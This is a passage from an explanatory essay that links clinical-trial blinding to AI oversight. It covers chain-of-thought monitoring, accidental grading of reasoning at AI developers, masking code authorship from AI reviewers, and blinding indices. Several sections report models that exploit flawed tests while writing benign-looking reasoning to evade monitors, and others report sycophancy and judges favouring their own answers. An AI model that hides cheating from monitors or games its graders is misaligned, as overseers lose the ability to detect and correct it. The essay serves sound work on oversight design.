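| Cheats without writing so | 10 | 10 |

If the grader can't see the reasoning, the flawed test still rewards cheating, but the agent gains nothing by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning. A separate monitor may read the agent's admission there, and the team can repair the test. If the grader can see the reasoning, open cheating earns less reward than honest work, so the penalty may reduce cheating at first. But once some attempts cheat without mentioning it, they earn the most reward, and training makes them more common. The team then has an agent that cheats and a monitor that finds no sign of it in the reasoning. This can happen without any intention to deceive, as long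 as the attempts vary enough that some cheat silently and training reinforces them.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues found, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises their result, that agents under strong training pressure from a monitor continued to exploit the tests while their reasoning looked benign. A team that leaves the monitor out of training to avoid this gives up a signal that might have improved the agent's behaviour, a loss known as the "monitorability tax".

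Anwar and colleagues produced a similar result with a small model, Qwen 7B, and a deliberately flawed maths task. Any negative number earned the same reward as the correct answer. A monitor checked the reasoning for signs that the model was exploiting the flaw, and the model also earned reward for passing this check. The model learned to write reasoning that looked like a real attempt at the problem and then give an answer that exploited the flaw.

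They also tested a way to counter this, which rewards the model when its reasoning helps to predict its output:

bonus ∝ log P(output given its own reasoning) − log (average P(output given the reasoning from each of 16 attempts))

If the reasoning works towards 12 but the answer is −5, the reasoning makes −5 no more likely than reasoning from other attempts does, so the bonus is small. Adding the bonus reduced both the exploitation and the misleading reasoning, even though the monitor's verdicts still counted towards the reward. This is some evidence that developers could train against a monitor without making it ineffective. But the experiment used a small model and an obvious flaw, and Anwar and colleagues' own proof shows that a close link between reasoning and output does not guarantee that the reasoning reveals the fault a monitor is looking for. Hiding the reasoning from graders is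 the safer default until someone shows that the method works on much larger models.

### Rewarding outputs can still change the reasoning

The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so a habit that training instils in one can spread to the other. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports toy experiments that penalised a model for mentioning in its output that it had cheated. The model stopped mentioning it in its reasoning too, though the reward did not depend on the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues likewise found that reasoning could become less revealing without any pressure on it.

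An agent's reasoning may also omit something the agent learned in training. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to decide loan applications by a simple biased rule, such as approving every Canadian. After training, it decided entirely by attributes such as nationality or gender but rarely mentioned them in its reasoning. A monitor would have had to compare decisions across many applicants to notice the bias.

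Evidence from GPT-6 Astra suggests that the largest models have this problem too. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did no significant direct grading of Astra's reasoning, yet the reasoning became less useful to monitors and Astra gained more control over what it writes in it. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase this control. Better basic training and some architectural changes also let models do more without written reasoning. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, though they call their measures of monitorability and control imperfect proxies.

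These findings weaken the claim that blinding the grader preserves the reasoning. Blinding still has some value, because a grader that reads the reasoning can penalise any admission in it, while one that reads only the output can affect the reasoning only indirectly. But the findings suggest taking care over what the grader penalises in the output. If the coding agent's final report admits that the patch recognises the tests, the grader should mark down the patch, not the admission. Otherwise an agent that cheats scores higher by leaving this out of its report, and it may start leaving it out of its reasoning too.

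### When graders saw the reasoning by accident

Two leading developers have disclosed that they failed to keep this mask in place. In its risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said a technical error had given reward code, the software that computes training scores, access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error was confined to training on graphical computer use, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

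*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, an outside critique, describes two earlier cases. In Opus 4.6's training, a separate error let graders see the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end. Graders could also see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this.

OpenAI accidentally gave graders access to the reasoning of several recent models during training. It found the problem after it built a system to detect such exposure and scanned past training runs. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation that read OpenAI's account before publication.

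Neither company knows of serious damage, but Anthropic admits it can't tell how much the exposure affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It thinks the exposure plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one test, the model solved maths problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning, so it was probably not hiding information in the exact wording. However, the test can't detect thoughts the model has learned to leave out of its written reasoning.

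One commenter on the critique argued that the exposure was harmless because the affected tasks reward completion, regardless of the model's reasoning. This is persuasive for a program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, but less so for a model that scores general quality, which may well give a lower score for a stated plan to cheat. According to Anthropic's report, such preference models received the reasoning in some cases.

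OpenAI looked for damage more directly. Seeing the reasoning did not measurably change the grader's scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected training. The company also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got the same monitorability score. Redwood found that this removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure had raised about deploying the models.

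The remaining doubt is about rare statements. Redwood imagines that a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts and that the grader marks down only those:

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 15 attempts in a million

The average scores would hardly change, and neither would a monitorability score based on other behaviour. But frontier training is so large that even this small share could exceed the total training in most experiments on the subject, and the model might learn never to mention such goals. Redwood estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the error suppressed concerning statements of this kind. OpenAI's other experiments found no substantial change in the properties they measured, even though most of them exposed more samples than any released model's training did. Redwood finds this compelling for those properties but not for rare admissions.

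A paired test can detect this kind of exposure. The team takes a completed attempt, changes only the reasoning, and runs the reward code again. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the reasoning is reaching the grader. The critique also suggests that someone read 100 random inputs to the reward code. If exposure occurs in 8% of episodes, a sample of that size would miss it only about once in 4,000 tries. If it occurs in 0.01%, the sample would catch it less than 1% of the time, so detecting rare exposure requires the automated test. The critique estimates that a fairly reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks of work.

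### One overseer grades, another reads

The agent's reasoning needs to be both used and protected, so the work of oversight is divided, much as clinical trials separate staff who know the treatment from those who assess outcomes.

| | Grader | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the patch and test results | Yes | Yes |
| Reads the agent's reasoning | No | Yes |
| Where the verdict goes | Into training | To people who investigate |
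| Main cost | Misses cheating that only the reasoning reveals | Can't directly train the agent to stop |

The two overseers can be copies of the same model if they run in separate sessions and the monitor's verdict has no influence on the reward. The second condition is hard to meet fully, because a monitor is useful only if the team acts on its alarms. Anthropic says that it doesn't train directly against its monitors but that their findings do inform its training.

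To limit this feedback, the company borrows the machine learning practice of keeping test data separate from training data. When a monitor or an audit finds a problem, developers build a simple evaluation that recreates it and use that evaluation to compare possible fixes. They take the training data for the fix from different situations. They don't use the monitors to develop the fix, so they can still use them to check whether it worked in cases it did not target.

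Suppose the monitor finds a coding agent recognising its tests. The team should repair the tests, so that cheating earns no reward whether or not the agent admits it. Deleting only the flagged attempts from the training data would leave in the attempts that cheated without saying so, and would therefore reward the agent for not mentioning its cheating. Deleting every attempt at the faulty task would be safer. Anthropic discloses a related exception to its own rule. Filters that could read the reasoning helped to select some of the earlier models' transcripts that it used to train Mythos Preview.

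## How masks are made and how they leak

Software errors at Anthropic and OpenAI gave graders access to reasoning the companies had meant to hide. Blinding in trials also fails through ordinary mistakes, such as a patient mentioning her therapist or an assessor opening the wrong file. Trialists have procedures for preventing such leaks and repairing the damage, most of which have a counterpart in AI oversight. But these procedures do not help when the treatment itself reveals who received it.

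### Keeping an assessor blind

Talking therapies are difficult to blind because the patient and the therapist both know which treatment the patient is getting, which leaves only the outcome assessor to blind. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reviewed 52 trials published in leading psychiatry journals in 2023 and 2024. Forty-four reported that their assessors were blinded, but only 27 of those said how. The 27 trials used six groups of procedures, and many used more than one. The last column of the table gives a possible version of each for an AI code reviewer.

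| Procedure | Trials | Example from a trial | Counterpart in code review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting what patients reveal | 16 | Remind patients at each assessment not to mention their treatment | Strip names and signatures from the patch |
| Tracking breaches | 12 | Assessors record when they learn a patient's treatment, or guess it | Log every review in which the author's name got through |
| Replacing unblinded assessors | 11 | A different assessor carries out the later assessments | Repeat the review in a new conversation |
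| Managing talk within the team | 9 | Assessors leave meetings before anyone discusses treatment | Keep other agents' messages about the author away from the reviewer |
| Separating roles | 8 | An unblinded colleague tells patients which treatment they will get | Let a separate program match patches to authors |
| Separating records | 6 | Assessors have no access to clinical notes | Block the reviewer's access to the project's history |

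The last row matters more as reviewers become agents. A reviewer that can run commands could look up the patch in the project's version history, which records who made each change.

Many of the leaks O'Keeffe describes are easy to overlook. If a trial compares therapy with a waiting list, an assessor who sees a patient arrive for a session knows which arm that patient is in. An assessor who hands out a questionnaire about the patient's relationship with the therapist learns the same thing, because the questionnaire makes sense only for patients who have a therapist. Patients who agreed not to mention their treatment may still use terms they learned in therapy.

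Trials therefore also need a plan for breaches. In eight of the 12 trials that tracked blinding, assessors recorded when they had learned a patient's treatment. Seven trials, including three of those eight, had assessors guess the treatment. O'Keeffe prefers records to guesses, because a guess may reflect only how well the patient is doing, and the indices for detecting leaks have the same problem. Records, however, omit any breach the assessor doesn't notice or admit.

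Replacing the assessor protects later assessments but not the one in which the breach occurred. Two trials could also repair that assessment because they recorded the interviews. If a patient revealed the treatment, someone could edit out that part and have a blinded rater score the rest.

Nobody knows how well these procedures work, and O'Keeffe calls for studies that compare them. Eleven of the 27 trials reported procedures from only one of the six groups, and two reported procedures from all six. These counts cover only what the trial reports mention, which may be less than what the teams did.

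### When the treatment gives itself away

In 1975, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health published a trial of vitamin C for colds in the institutes' own employees. Colds were 17% shorter in the group with the highest dose than in the placebo group. But some participants had tasted the contents of their capsules, and vitamin C is sour while the lactose placebo was sweet. The researchers found a benefit among participants who had guessed their treatment correctly, but not among those who had guessed wrong. They concluded that the broken blinding might explain the result as well as the vitamin could, and textbooks have used the trial as a warning ever since.

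Hemilä and Chalker (2022), in *Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine*, reject this conclusion. They advocate vitamin C, but two of their objections are good. The analysis of guesses left out 105 of the 249 colds, and the benefit was larger among those 105 than in the trial as a whole. The benefit may also have led to correct guesses, since a participant whose cold clears up quickly has reason to think the capsules contain vitamin C. In a later trial whose placebo looked and tasted the same as the vitamin, participants still guessed better than chance. The 1975 trial is therefore good evidence that its capsules leaked information about the treatment, but not that the leak produced the benefit.

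Researchers can prevent taste from revealing which treatment a participant is taking. For a trial published in 1972, researchers changed the vitamin tablet as well as the placebo, because they could not easily imitate the strong flavour of pure vitamin C. They blended artificial orange flavouring into the vitamin tablet and used citric acid and the same flavouring in the placebo. Before the trial, they asked 30 people to taste both tablets and pick out the vitamin, and 14 chose correctly. At the end, about half of the 818 participants said they did not know what they had taken, and the rest guessed right and wrong in almost equal numbers.

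No flavouring can hide the effects of MDMA (ecstasy). Lykos Therapeutics tested the drug alongside psychotherapy as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), comparing it with an inert placebo. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) described such studies as "nearly impossible to blind" in a briefing document for its advisers. At the end of the second of two large trials, 49 of the 52 participants on MDMA who answered a survey thought or were certain that they had received it. On placebo, 33 of 44 thought or were certain that they had not. Most of the MDMA group cited a positive mental or emotional effect as a reason, and most of the placebo group said they had felt nothing. Trialists call this functional unblinding. The staff who sat with the participants could probably tell as well.

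Lykos tried to protect the outcome assessment by having a central pool of raters interview participants by video. The raters did not know the treatment, the design of the study, which visit they were assessing, or what side effects anyone had reported. This should have kept the raters' own hopes from influencing the scores, but participants' hopes could still influence them because the raters relied on participants' accounts of their symptoms. Both trials found a significant benefit, but the FDA could not determine how much of it came from expectation.

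In 2016 the agency had suggested a comparison drug with noticeable effects, either niacin or a low dose of MDMA. Lykos objected that niacin might worsen PTSD symptoms and that low doses of MDMA had increased some patients' anxiety. A comparison drug that harms patients also makes the real drug look better.

In June 2024, the FDA's advisers voted against recommending approval of MDMA as a treatment for PTSD (Kekatos and Nissen, 2024). According to Managed Healthcare Executive, those who doubted that the drug worked raised functional unblinding as a concern. The FDA rejected the application that August (*Psychedelics and FDA Approval*, Yale Journal on Regulation). The agency had also found gaps in the data on the drug's safety for the heart and liver, so unblinding was not the only problem.

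Regulators have not found a general solution since. The FDA published its final guidance on psychedelic trials on July 13, 2026. According to King & Spalding's *FDA’s New Psychedelic Drug Guidance Paves a Path to Approval* (2026), the agency encourages companies to propose new methods. In October, Alva's *Blinding, Ethics, and Safety Safeguards in Psychedelic Clinical Research* (2026) still called functional unblinding a major methodological issue.

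AI oversight has versions of both problems. A reviewer that never sees the author's name can still absorb bias if it relies on a summary by an agent that saw the name, much as the MDMA raters relied on unblinded patients. And if one model usually writes better patches than other models, a patch's quality is a clue to its author, which the team can't hide because the reviewer has to judge quality. A reviewer that recognises a strong author may then check the rest of the patch less carefully.

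### Telling a model to ignore a fact

The easiest mask to make for an AI overseer is an instruction, such as "ignore who wrote this patch". *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested such instructions on two models, the small Qwen2.5-7B and the much more capable GPT-4.1.

Their first dataset has 65 scenarios in which someone must make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. Each scenario comes in eight versions, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups, which makes 520 prompts. The versions otherwise differ only in grammar. A ninth version mentions neither race nor gender and refers to the person as "they", so the model's answer to it is the blinded one.

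The researchers compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two answers:

log odds = ln (probability of "yes" ÷ probability of "no")

distance = |log odds with race and gender − log odds without them|

A distance of 0 means the details had no influence. A distance of 1.34, Qwen's average without any instruction, multiplies or divides the odds of a "yes" by about 3.8. That would move a model from a 50% chance of approving a loan to 79% or 21%. If the model is already almost certain, a shift of this size may not change its answer.

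| What the model was asked to do | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the models further from their blinded answers. They reduced some of the average differences between groups, though both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions, and Qwen still favoured women. Both results are possible because a model can treat groups more equally while changing its answers for everyone. When asked to answer as if they did not know, the models said "yes" much more readily, especially where their blinded answer was "no".

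In some scenarios the models overcorrected. GPT-4.1 slightly favoured men for a scholarship without instructions, but favoured women by a larger margin when told to answer as if it did not know the applicant's gender. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suspected that conscientious doctors also overcorrect when they know which treatment a patient received.

An instruction to ignore the author could likewise change how many patches a reviewer approves, whoever wrote them. A team that checked only whether two authors' patches now had equal approval rates would miss this change. Both models tested are old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. But to find out, the team would have to compare the instructed reviewer with a blinded one, and a team that has a blinded reviewer can use it without needing the instruction.

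### Deleting the fact

Deletion works only if the model never sees the original. Christian and Mazor gave the models a full scenario and asked for a version without race or gender. They then inserted a correctly redacted version into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and told the model to consider only that text. The average difference between groups was no longer significant, but the answers were further from the blinded ones than with no attempt at masking, at distances of 3.81 for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1. The original scenario was still in the conversation, and the models could not ignore it.

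For the same reason, removing a coding agent's name from its patch does little good if the agent reviews the patch in the same conversation where it wrote the code.

Even deletion from a fresh prompt can be incomplete, because a fact often appears in several places. Deleting "male" or "female" doesn't hide a person's sex if a gendered pronoun remains. In code, the author's name might be in the filename, a comment, the description of the change or the version history. A program can search all of these for names on a list, but it will miss a comment such as "as I explained in my earlier fix", which could identify the author to a reviewer who has seen that fix.

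### Rewriting the text

An answer's style remains after its author's name is removed. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested whether rewriting an answer could stop a judge from favouring it as its own. Two models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, with four options each, and explained their choices. A judge, sometimes one of the two models, then decided which answer was better. The study concentrates on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, so that a vote for itself was always a mistake.

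In the first test, a model that was not among the judges replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. This made the judges worse at recognising their own answers and more willing to vote against them. Kimi-K2, for example, picked the correct answer in 32.2% of these pairs, up from 28.8%, and Mistral-Small-24B in 33.5%, up from 26.8%. The judges were still wrong about two thirds of the time.

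The swap could have worked by making the answer worse. To check this, Mahbub and Feng hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the swap. The raters found no difference in quality. In a second check, the swap affected a judge's votes much more when one answer was its own than when both came from other models. On all pairs with one correct answer, including those where the judge had been right, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three, by at most 2.8 points (DeepSeek-V3).

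In the second test, each judge paraphrased its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The judges became better at identifying their own original answer, and they voted for it more often even though it was wrong. Mahbub and Feng had expected the opposite, because changing two words had helped a little and paraphrasing should remove every difference in style.

Mahbub and Feng attribute this to shared belief. When the answers don't differ in style, a judge picks the one it agrees with, which is usually its own. To separate the influence of style from that of belief, they paired each model's chosen answer with the other model's explanation. The three stronger judges became more likely to accept the competitor's correct answer when it came with an explanation they had written, so style did influence them. The two weaker judges instead became more likely to choose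 their own wrong answer when a competitor had explained it.

Some of the self-preference that returned after paraphrasing could also be a reasonable reaction to a worse text. A judge that misunderstood the story may have garbled a correct answer while paraphrasing it, and the quality checks mainly covered the synonyms.

Shared belief still limits what any mask can do. A reviewer who wrongly believes that the login library rejects empty passwords will approve a patch that relies on this, whoever wrote it. Hiding the author can't correct the belief, and hiding the claim would leave nothing to review. This leak through content resembles the way patients can guess they got an effective drug because they improve. But the reviewer's agreement with itself is not evidence about the patch in the way that a patient's recovery is evidence about the drug. The remedy is a reviewer with different beliefs,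 or an automatic login test.

Rewriting also worked on code, though less consistently. Another model restyled programs written by two Llama models, leaving the comments unchanged, and the researchers discarded the 2% that no longer produced the same output on the available tests. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own faulty program with a correct one by GPT-4o, it chose the correct one 39% of the time before the restyling and 50% after. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy in the same comparison with GPT-4o did not change.

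In all of these tests, the rewriting changed only one of the two texts. That is acceptable in an experiment, but in everyday use the rewriting could become a clue, as if only one of two pills had orange flavouring. A team should treat every patch the same way, as the 1972 vitamin trial treated its tablets. Mahbub and Feng did not test what happens when both answers are rewritten with synonyms.

### Passing a cleaned file to a separate context

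A model's context is all the text it can draw on in a session. If a team puts a cleaned file into a new context, the reviewing model hasn't seen what the team removed, and that information can leak only through what remains in the file.

Christian and Mazor let the models arrange this themselves, by giving them a tool to send a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and read the reply. The models did not use it much. GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and in 35% when told to answer as if it did not know them. When told only not to discriminate, the models almost never consulted one.

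The models also wrote flawed messages. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but 33% of the messages it wrote when told to ignore these details contained a gendered pronoun, as did 78% of Qwen's. Some messages left out the question, even though the copy could not see the earlier conversation.

The procedure failed when the models had to imagine a blinded answer. The researchers then supplied correctly redacted prompts themselves and showed each model what its blinded copy had answered. Both models nearly always accepted the copy's answer. Their decisions no longer significantly favoured any group, and were closer to the blinded answers than when the models had no instruction.

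The second dataset tests sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. It contains 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about when to wash up, with an account from each side. Each prompt labels one account as the user's and the other as the opponent's. Swapping the labels and the order of the accounts gives four versions of each dispute, or 240 prompts in total, so every account appears under both labels.

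Both models sided heavily with the user. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it biased against the user, while Qwen kept siding strongly with the user whatever the instruction. For the blinded copy, the researchers replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". Seeing the copy's verdict reduced the bias much more than any instruction did, but did not eliminate it. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that did not.

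Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they had an unbiased answer and overruled it. "Knowingly" may be too strong, because the preference for the user could have influenced the final answer without the model representing it as a bias. Either way, the message to the copy, the reply and the final answer are all recorded, so a person can see what the model withheld and where it departed from the copy's blinded answer.

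A team can avoid the overruling by making the blinded verdict final. If a coding agent needs approval for its patch, the software should send the cleaned patch to a new context and act on the verdict without asking the agent. The agent could still appeal to a person, who would see both opinions.

Consulting a fresh copy helps only with facts outside the work, because the copy shares the original's taste and blind spots.

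### Who removes the facts

Somebody has to see a fact to remove it. In the DNA procedure that Krane and colleagues proposed, a case manager who does not interpret the samples does this job. Trials assign it to unblinded staff, but O'Keeffe warns that small teams struggle with this because the same few people have to run the trial and assess its outcomes. In AI oversight, a program or another model can do the masking, but the reviewer should not.

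A simple program with fixed rules is better than a model for masking names and labels. It treats every patch the same way, whoever wrote it, and is easy to test on patches that contain known names. A standard formatting tool can also lay out all code in the same way, which removes some differences in style without changing how the code behaves.

Deeper rewriting needs a model, which might improve one author's patches more than another's, or leave traces of its own style that raise the scores given by a judge from the same family. Mahbub and Feng used an outside model for the synonyms to avoid favouring any judge, and a team should choose a masking model from a family that includes none of the authors or judges.

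The masker could also repair the work by accident. Suppose the agent's patch blocks empty passwords but writes every password to a log file, and the rewriting model drops the logging line because it looks like leftover debugging code. The reviewer approves the safe version, and the team then installs the unsafe original. Running the same tests on both versions would not reveal the difference if no test checks the log file. For a security review, masking only names and layout is therefore safer, even though some style will leak. Heavier rewriting suits comparisons between models, where a single altered patch does less harm.

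Each masked file needs a check before it reaches the reviewer. A program can search it for forbidden names and list every line the masker changed. A second model can look for indirect clues, such as pronouns or references to earlier work. Someone should also read a random sample of the files in full, since both automatic checks will miss the kinds of leak nobody thought of.

The team also needs a log, with an entry for every review that records:

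- the original file and the exact text that the reviewer received
- which facts the masker removed, and which version of the masker did it
- the reviewer's verdict, and any later decision to overrule it
- any breach, how the team discovered it, and what it did next

When the team discovers a breach, it can correct the file and repeat the review in a new context, much as edited recordings were scored again in the two therapy trials. It should keep the first verdict in the log, marked as unblinded. If the same fault in the masker affected a thousand reviews, the team can find them all only by using the log.

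The log contains everything the masker removed, so it belongs with the trial's list of treatment assignments, where the assessor can't open it. Otherwise, a reviewer with permission to search the project's files could find the author's name in the log, even if the masker had cleaned the patch carefully.

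## Testing whether a mask holds

An overseer can sometimes recognise who wrote a patch even after a team removes every mention of the author, so the team needs to check whether the mask works. Trialists usually check theirs by asking blinded people to guess what they were not told. The results are harder to interpret than they look, and trialists disagree about whether the test is worth running. With AI overseers, a team can avoid some of the difficulties by asking for the guess and the verdict in separate sessions.

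### Turning guesses into a number

The blinded person chooses between the two treatments, often with "don't know" as a third option. If the mask works, the guesses should be unrelated to the real treatment. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare three ways of summarising the answers. Heejung Bang proposed one of them with two colleagues in 2004, and trialists calculate it separately for each arm:

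Bang index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) ÷ all answers

The index runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means right and wrong guesses are equally common. "Don't know" answers count only in the total, so they pull the index towards 0. At −1, everyone guesses wrong. Arandjelović (2012) points out in *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* that people who are consistently wrong have noticed a real difference between the treatments and misread it, so a value of −1 is not a sign of good blinding.

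Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, compare the two arms directly:

Simple index = share of the treated arm guessing "treatment" − share of the control arm guessing "treatment"

This also runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that both arms hold the same beliefs, correct or not. Petroff and colleagues prefer not to offer "don't know" as an answer. When a trial has offered it, they split those answers equally between the two guesses, while Muñoz Laguna and colleagues exclude them. This choice can change the result a great deal.

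The James index, from 1996, gives one figure between 0 and 1 for the whole trial. It measures how far the guesses disagree with the real treatments, compared with the disagreement expected by chance. A "don't know" counts as full disagreement and a wrong guess as half. The index is 0 if everyone guesses correctly, about 0.5 if everyone guesses at random, and 1 if everyone answers "don't know".

What patients mean by "don't know" can depend on who asks them. In a trial comparing a heart procedure with a sham, Petroff and colleagues found that 29% of patients at one site gave this answer, compared with 72% at another. They attribute the gap to how staff and patients talked to each other. But patients who give this answer can also be truly unsure. In a trial of a cholesterol drug that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed, unsure patients were asked again and had to guess. Among those who did,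 48% of patients on the drug and 44% of those on the placebo guessed that they were on the drug.

### Cardiologists guessing between an AI and a person

*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) used the guess test in a trial about overseeing AI. The task was to measure ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. For each of 3,495 ultrasound scans, either an AI or a sonographer (a specialist in taking such scans) first traced the outline of the chamber. One of ten cardiologists then checked the tracing, corrected it if necessary, and guessed who had made it. The AI could have traced every heartbeat in the recording, but that would have revealed the tracing's source, so the researchers showed only one beat.

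| First reading by | Guessed AI | Guessed sonographer | Unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 557 | 427 | 756 | 1,740 |
| Sonographer | 418 | 573 | 764 | 1,755 |

The Bang index for each arm uses all the answers in its row:

AI readings: (557 − 427) ÷ 1,740 = 0.07

sonographer readings: (573 − 418) ÷ 1,755 = 0.09

The text of the article has these two values the wrong way round, but the counts settle the matter. For the Simple index, leaving out the unsure answers, the cardiologists guessed "AI" for 557 of 984 AI readings and 418 of 991 sonographer readings:

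0.566 − 0.422 = 0.14

Dividing the unsure answers equally would give 0.08 instead.

Trialists typically regard a Bang index between −0.2 and 0.2 as good blinding, and both values are well inside that range. But He and colleagues go too far when they conclude in their summary that the cardiologists could not tell the two sources apart. The 95% confidence intervals that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues calculated, 0.04 to 0.11 and 0.05 to 0.12, both exclude 0, and 57% of the definite guesses were right. Those intervals may be somewhat too narrow because only ten cardiologists made all the guesses, but the most likely explanation is a small, real leak. He and colleagues acknowledge such a small signal later in the article. No accepted threshold exists for judging the 0.14.

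Whether the leak matters depends on what it could have done to the trial's main result. The cardiologists made a substantial correction, of more than 5%, to 16.8% of the AI readings and 27.2% of the sonographer readings, a difference of 10.4 percentage points. If they went easier on tracings that they believed came from the AI, some of that difference would be bias. A rough estimate is:

bias from belief ≈ difference in belief between the arms × effect of belief on the verdict

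The cardiologists guessed "AI" for 32.0% of AI readings and 23.8% of sonographer readings, a difference of 8.2 points, and were unsure equally often in both arms. Suppose that believing a tracing came from the AI rather than a sonographer lowered the chance of a substantial correction by 20 points. The difference in guesses would then explain 0.082 × 20, or about 1.6 points, of the 10.4-point difference in substantial corrections. Even if belief alone had decided every correction, it would explain at most 8.2 points. This assumes that the recorded guesses match what the cardiologists believed while making corrections, which nobody can check.

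Arandjelović suggests a different safeguard, comparing results only between people who made the same guess. The heart trial allows this. Where the cardiologist guessed "AI", the average correction was 3.64% for AI readings and 3.82% for sonographer readings. Where the guess was "sonographer", it was 3.38% for AI and 4.00% for sonographers, and where the cardiologist was unsure, it was 1.85% and 3.56%. The AI's advantage was largest when the cardiologist was unsure, which is hard to explain by favouritism. But the cardiologists guessed after making their corrections, so having to correct a tracing heavily may have influenced the guess.

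*Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* reports a later trial with a similar design, in which the mask held better. Senior radiologists tried to tell whether an AI or a junior colleague had prepared the material they were shown, and were right 407 times, wrong 378 times and unsure 734 times.

### When the indices disagree

The indices give similar results for the heart trial, but not for other patterns of answers. The first four rows below are invented examples from Petroff and colleagues, with 100 people in each arm, and the last is a real acupuncture trial. Guesses are listed as treatment / control / unsure.

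| Treated arm | Control arm | James | Bang (treated, control) | Simple, unsure left out | Simple, unsure divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 / 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 / 50 | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 / 0 / 85 | 0 / 15 / 85 | 0.85 | 0.15, 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | −1, −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 33 / 11 / 0 | 36 / 9 / 0 | 0.52 | 0.50, −0.60 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

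The James index gives the same score to a trial in which everyone guessed at random and one in which half the participants knew their treatment. It also gives its best possible score when everyone guesses wrong. In the third row, 30 people out of 200 guessed, and all 30 were right. The blinding looks like a complete failure if the unsure answers are left out, but like a success by the James index and the usual Bang threshold. The counts are more informative than any of the indices because they suggest that something revealed the treatment to only a minority.

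In the acupuncture trial, about three quarters of the patients in each arm thought that they had received real acupuncture. The proportion was slightly higher in the sham arm, so patients' beliefs could not have favoured either arm by much, even though the Bang index of 0.50 in the treated arm, taken alone, suggests that the mask failed.

*Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios* (Bang, 2016) supports this with a simulation. In one version, the treatment had no effect, but people who believed they had received it overstated their results by an average of 0.2 standard deviations, and people who believed they were untreated understated theirs by the same amount. The comparison showed no bias when both arms leaned towards believing they were treated (indices of 0.4 and −0.4), but it showed a false effect of 0.16 standard deviations when both leaned towards the truth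 (0.4 and 0.4). *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking*, an analysis of a manual therapy trial, likewise suggests that a shared belief in having been treated may be the best that such trials can achieve.

The Simple index is therefore the most useful single figure for a team comparing two coding agents. If a reviewer guesses that a famous model wrote every patch, that belief can't give either agent an advantage over the other. But the reviewer may still be too lenient with every patch, which matters to a team that mainly wants to keep bad code off its website. The Bang index for each agent would reveal this one-sided guessing.

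The usual thresholds for labeling a trial "blinded" or "unblinded" deserve little weight. Arandjelović objects that one person's answer can move a trial from the first label to the second when nothing important has changed. Reporting a confidence interval instead avoids this problem.

### Should trialists test blinding at all?

Few blinded trials test whether the blinding worked. Sackett (2007), in *Measuring the success of blinding in RCTs*, cites two reviews in which only 2% and 8% of blinded trials had done so. He called such testing a "mug's game" and thought the other trials had missed little by not doing it.

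*Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials* (Webster, Bishop and colleagues, 2021) describes his main example, a stroke-prevention trial of aspirin and another drug, sulfinpyrazone. The doctors expected sulfinpyrazone to work better, so they guessed that the patients who did well were taking it, but aspirin was more effective. Their guesses were related to the treatment only because it had affected the patients' health and the doctors had drawn the wrong conclusion. A guess test can't distinguish this from a leak through, say, the taste of a pill.

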